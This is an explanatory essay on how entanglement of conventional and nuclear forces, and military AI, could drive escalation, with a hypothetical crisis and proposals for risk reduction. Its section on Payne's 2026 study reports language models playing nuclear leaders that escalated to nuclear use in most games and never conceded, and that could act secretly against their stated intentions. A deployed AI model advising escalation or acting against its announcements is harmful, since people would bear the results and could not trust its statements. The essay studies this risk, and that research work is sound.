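A state can also threaten its rival's nuclear forces without intending to, because conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment, which specialists call entanglement. The Atlantic Council (2021) counts Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) and Caitlin Talmadge's 2017 article on China among the main works on the subject. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) focuses on satellites, radars and communications that serve both kinds of force.

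American early-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles, but they also alert the defences that shoot down conventional ones. In a war over Taiwan, China might attack the satellites so that its conventional missiles could reach American bases. If the satellites had only a nuclear purpose, an attack on them would be a fairly clear sign of a coming nuclear strike, according to War on the Rocks. Because they have two purposes, American officers would have to guess whether a nuclear strike was coming.

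Acton describes three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear war. The most familiar is crisis instability, in which a state fears for its nuclear weapons and feels pressure to use them. The second is "misinterpreted warning", in which a state wrongly concludes that its enemy is about to use nuclear weapons. The third is the "damage-limitation window". The United States plans to reduce the harm it would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before they are launched, and it would need good sensors to find them. If it were losing those sensors, it might feel it had to attack those weapons while it still could.

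In a preface he added later, Acton stressed that the United States could not deprive Russia or China of its second-strike capability. He argues that leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they may not understand how badly it would work. A secure Chinese arsenal would therefore remove one source of danger but leave the other two.

American attacks could cause the same confusion in Beijing or Moscow. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) explains that China's DF-26 missile reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. American forces hunting conventional missiles might therefore destroy nuclear ones by mistake. Acton told Ploughshares, in *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, that this would be "extremely escalatory" from China's perspective. A navy searching for attack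 submarines might seem to be searching for missile submarines. Even spying is risky, since an engineer who finds foreign code in a command network may not know whether it is meant to copy data or destroy the system.

This argument rests on technology and military doctrine, and no war between major nuclear powers has tested it. It also predates the current AI race, so AI at most adds to the risk by making sensors and data links more attractive targets. Acton and his colleagues found that few people in China or Russia regarded accidental escalation as a serious risk. They argue that this lack of concern makes such escalation more likely, since leaders who dismiss the danger take fewer precautions and are quicker to assume the worst in a war.

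### A crisis step by step

In a hypothetical crisis, a lagging state and an ally of the leading state both claim an island, and two of their ships collide. The leading state sends a fleet. Its newspapers have reported for months that its software can track vehicles from orbit.

In a crisis, the lagging state might order its mobile launchers out of their garrisons so that they survive an attack. Acton and his colleagues warn that a rival could mistake this dispersal for preparation to fire. Hersman, Younis and colleagues make a similar point about surveillance, because dispersal can look escalatory only to a rival that detects it. With better AI, the rival would detect more dispersals. The crisis could end at this point if the lagging state told its rival what it was doing and kept most of the warheads in storage, but it may refuse because launchers without warheads cannot retaliate.

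The leading state's radar satellites find some of the launchers, and on the second day the lagging state jams the satellites. The jamming also disrupts a ground station that receives missile warnings. Officers in the leading state see launchers on the move and gaps in their own warning network. An engineer who could quickly establish that the disruption was accidental might prevent further escalation. A separate channel for nuclear warnings that the jamming could not reach might also prevent it.

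On the third day the leading state puts bombers on alert and sends submarines towards the lagging state's coast to deter an attack it now considers possible. But a missile fired from near the coast could arrive in ten minutes, so the lagging state mounts its warheads, prepares to launch on warning and gives some commanders authority to fire if they lose contact with the capital. The leading state could have avoided much of this by keeping its submarines further away. Each government has now taken the steps it would take before a nuclear war, though neither has decided to start one.

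Early on the fourth day, a satellite belonging to the lagging state falsely reports five missile launches. On an ordinary day officers would suspect a fault, as Petrov did in 1983, but after three days of crisis an attack seems quite plausible. The state's leader has about six minutes to decide whether to launch in response. The last chance to stop is to wait for a second sensor to confirm the attack, or for the first explosion, and a leader who believes that enough launchers would survive can wait. A call from the other capital might also help if the leader believed it.

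If a crisis offered four chances to prevent nuclear war, and each had an 80 percent probability of working, all four would fail 0.16 percent of the time. But people grow more frightened and have less time as a crisis continues, so later chances may be less likely to work. If the probabilities were 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent, all four would fail 1.2 percent of the time, more than seven times as often. The early chances are also the least risky to take, since nobody yet has to decide whether to trust a doubtful alarm.

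AI was one of several causes of escalation in this scenario. It made the lagging state fear for its launchers and helped the leading state find them. The other causes were ordinary radar satellites, jammers and submarines.

### What happened when language models played the leaders

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play rival leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Their makers have since released successors to all three. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

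The two imaginary states loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. One had better technology and more nuclear weapons, while the other had a larger army and a leader who took more risks. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced an intention. Both models then secretly chose their actions, which could differ from their announcements and took place at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

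At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two cases by escalating GPT-5.2's choices. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent reduced its level of violence only 25 percent of the time.

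GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost to both of the other models when there was no deadline, but won 75 percent of the games that had one. A lagging state might similarly escalate because it expects AI-equipped forces to defeat it within days. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

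The rules of the game probably explain much of the violence. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made concessions would usually lose territory, and no real cities were destroyed if it refused. Twenty-one games are also too few for precise percentages.

Payne tested language models, so his results are weak evidence of what Xi or Trump would do. They are more useful as a warning about AI advisers, because a model that seems restrained in one test may recommend nuclear strikes when given a deadline. Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave a US-China crisis to both language models and national security experts and found the models significantly more aggressive.

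### Reasons to expect caution

People fear nuclear war in a way that a program playing a game does not. Payne thinks this may partly explain why his results differ from history, since intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 grew out of an asymmetric response. The Soviet Union had far fewer intercontinental missiles than the United States, and it put shorter-range ones in Cuba partly to make up the difference. AI played no part, so the case is an analogy. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had planned to bomb the missile site if this happened, but he decided to wait. The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, and Kennedy privately promised to withdraw American ones from Turkey.

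Leaders also like to stay in control, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the known dangers of AI could make them more careful about where they use it. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite crises over Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and the border between China and the Soviet Union.

This record is encouraging but short. Suppose there have been ten crises in which nuclear use was a real possibility, and that each had a 10 percent chance of ending in it. There would still be about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten ended without nuclear use. So the record is good evidence that leaders do not use nuclear weapons readily, but it cannot rule out a risk that most people would find intolerable. Leaders in most of the real crises also had hours or days to think, and faster weapons and launch on warning could take that time away.

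### Reassurance and risk reduction

A leading state could reduce its rival's fear without giving up its lead. It could plan conventional operations to avoid nuclear forces and warning systems, keep its submarines away from the rival's coast in a crisis, and build spare communications so that losing one satellite would not cause panic. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) suggests making one senior official, such as the Pentagon's policy chief, responsible for considering these risks in every war plan and purchase.

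Acton argues that in a war over the Baltic states, where NATO has few troops, NATO would probably strike targets deep inside Russia, including command systems, to gain time to bring in reinforcements. A larger force stationed there permanently would reduce the need for such strikes, but it would be expensive, and Russia would find it provocative in peacetime.

A rival may not believe promises of restraint, since the leading state could break them in a war. Confidence-building measures help by giving each side information or a way to talk. Russia has agreements with both the United States and China to give notice of certain missile launches, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, but the United States and China have no such agreement with each other. China voluntarily warned Washington before missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026,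 so it seems to see some value in giving notice.

The United States and Russia also run nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange messages around the clock. On 11 September 2001, Washington used its centre to assure the Kremlin that American forces had not gone on alert because of Russia. China has no equivalent. In the imaginary crisis, such a centre could have carried the explanation for the dispersed launchers on the first day and a denial of the false launch on the fourth.

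Some rules need to be specific to AI. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships. The parties would share information about where they deploy military systems that use machine learning, and would have a forum for discussing malfunctions.

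The US-China dialogue on AI would be a natural place to negotiate this, but the two countries have not done so. The first formal talks, in Geneva in May 2024, probably did not deal with nuclear decisions, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Biden and Xi later pledged to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that would not help an officer work out why a satellite had stopped responding.

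Nuclear talks have been even more fragile. American and Chinese officials met in November 2023 to discuss arms control, but China later suspended the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised at Shenzhen in November 2026 still has no date. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers, but they announced no agreement to create one.

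The leaders' statement that a nuclear war cannot be won evidently helps governments that already want an agreement but does little to restrain one that does not. Reagan and Gorbachev first issued it in 1985, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits it with helping to prepare the way for the arms treaties of 1987 and 1991. Five nuclear powers repeated it in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). Russia, one of the five, invaded Ukraine the following month and made nuclear threats to keep other countries out of the war.

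At Shenzhen, China committed to discussing nuclear risks with the two larger powers. This is less of a change than it may seem. American and Chinese officials had already met at least three times in 2026 alongside talks among the five powers, according to Amuse on X's *China Will Soon Have 1,000 Nuclear Missiles*, which cites Arms Control Today. Launch notices and a crisis centre are the most promising subjects, since neither requires China to limit its arsenal. The American Conservative's *What Trump Can Get Out of the Trilateral Shenzhen Summit* warned before the meeting that an American demand for a three-way treaty could block smaller steps like these.

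### Would a leading state accept limits?

A sceptic would say that the state with the advantage has little reason to limit it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives this view some support. In its mathematical model, two countries choose whether to speed up their work on AGI at the expense of safety. Both are likely to speed up if the benefit of being first outweighs the risks they see in going faster. Cooperation becomes more stable only when the perceived risks are larger than the benefit.

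The same comparison applies to weapons that threaten a rival's deterrent. Suppose a leading state values such a weapon at 10 and the harm from a nuclear war at 5,000. It should give the weapon up if doing so lowers the chance of nuclear war by more than 0.2 percentage points (10 ÷ 5,000). But nobody can measure a change that small, and officials who favour the weapon will argue that it makes war less likely.

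The United States accepted strict limits on missile defence in the 1972 ABM Treaty, although its technology was ahead, because the Soviet Union could overwhelm any shield the Americans were likely to build. It left the treaty thirty years later, when it was much stronger than Russia and more worried about small attacks from other countries. This suggests that a leading state will accept limits when it doubts its advantage can make it safe, and drop them when it feels strong enough.

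The sceptic is therefore probably right about broad limits on AI or on Golden Dome, at least while Washington believes its lead will last. The objection is much weaker against launch notices, crisis centres and war plans that spare warning satellites. These measures take away very little of the leading state's advantage, and they protect it from a frightened rival with a few minutes to decide how to respond, a danger that its own strength makes worse.
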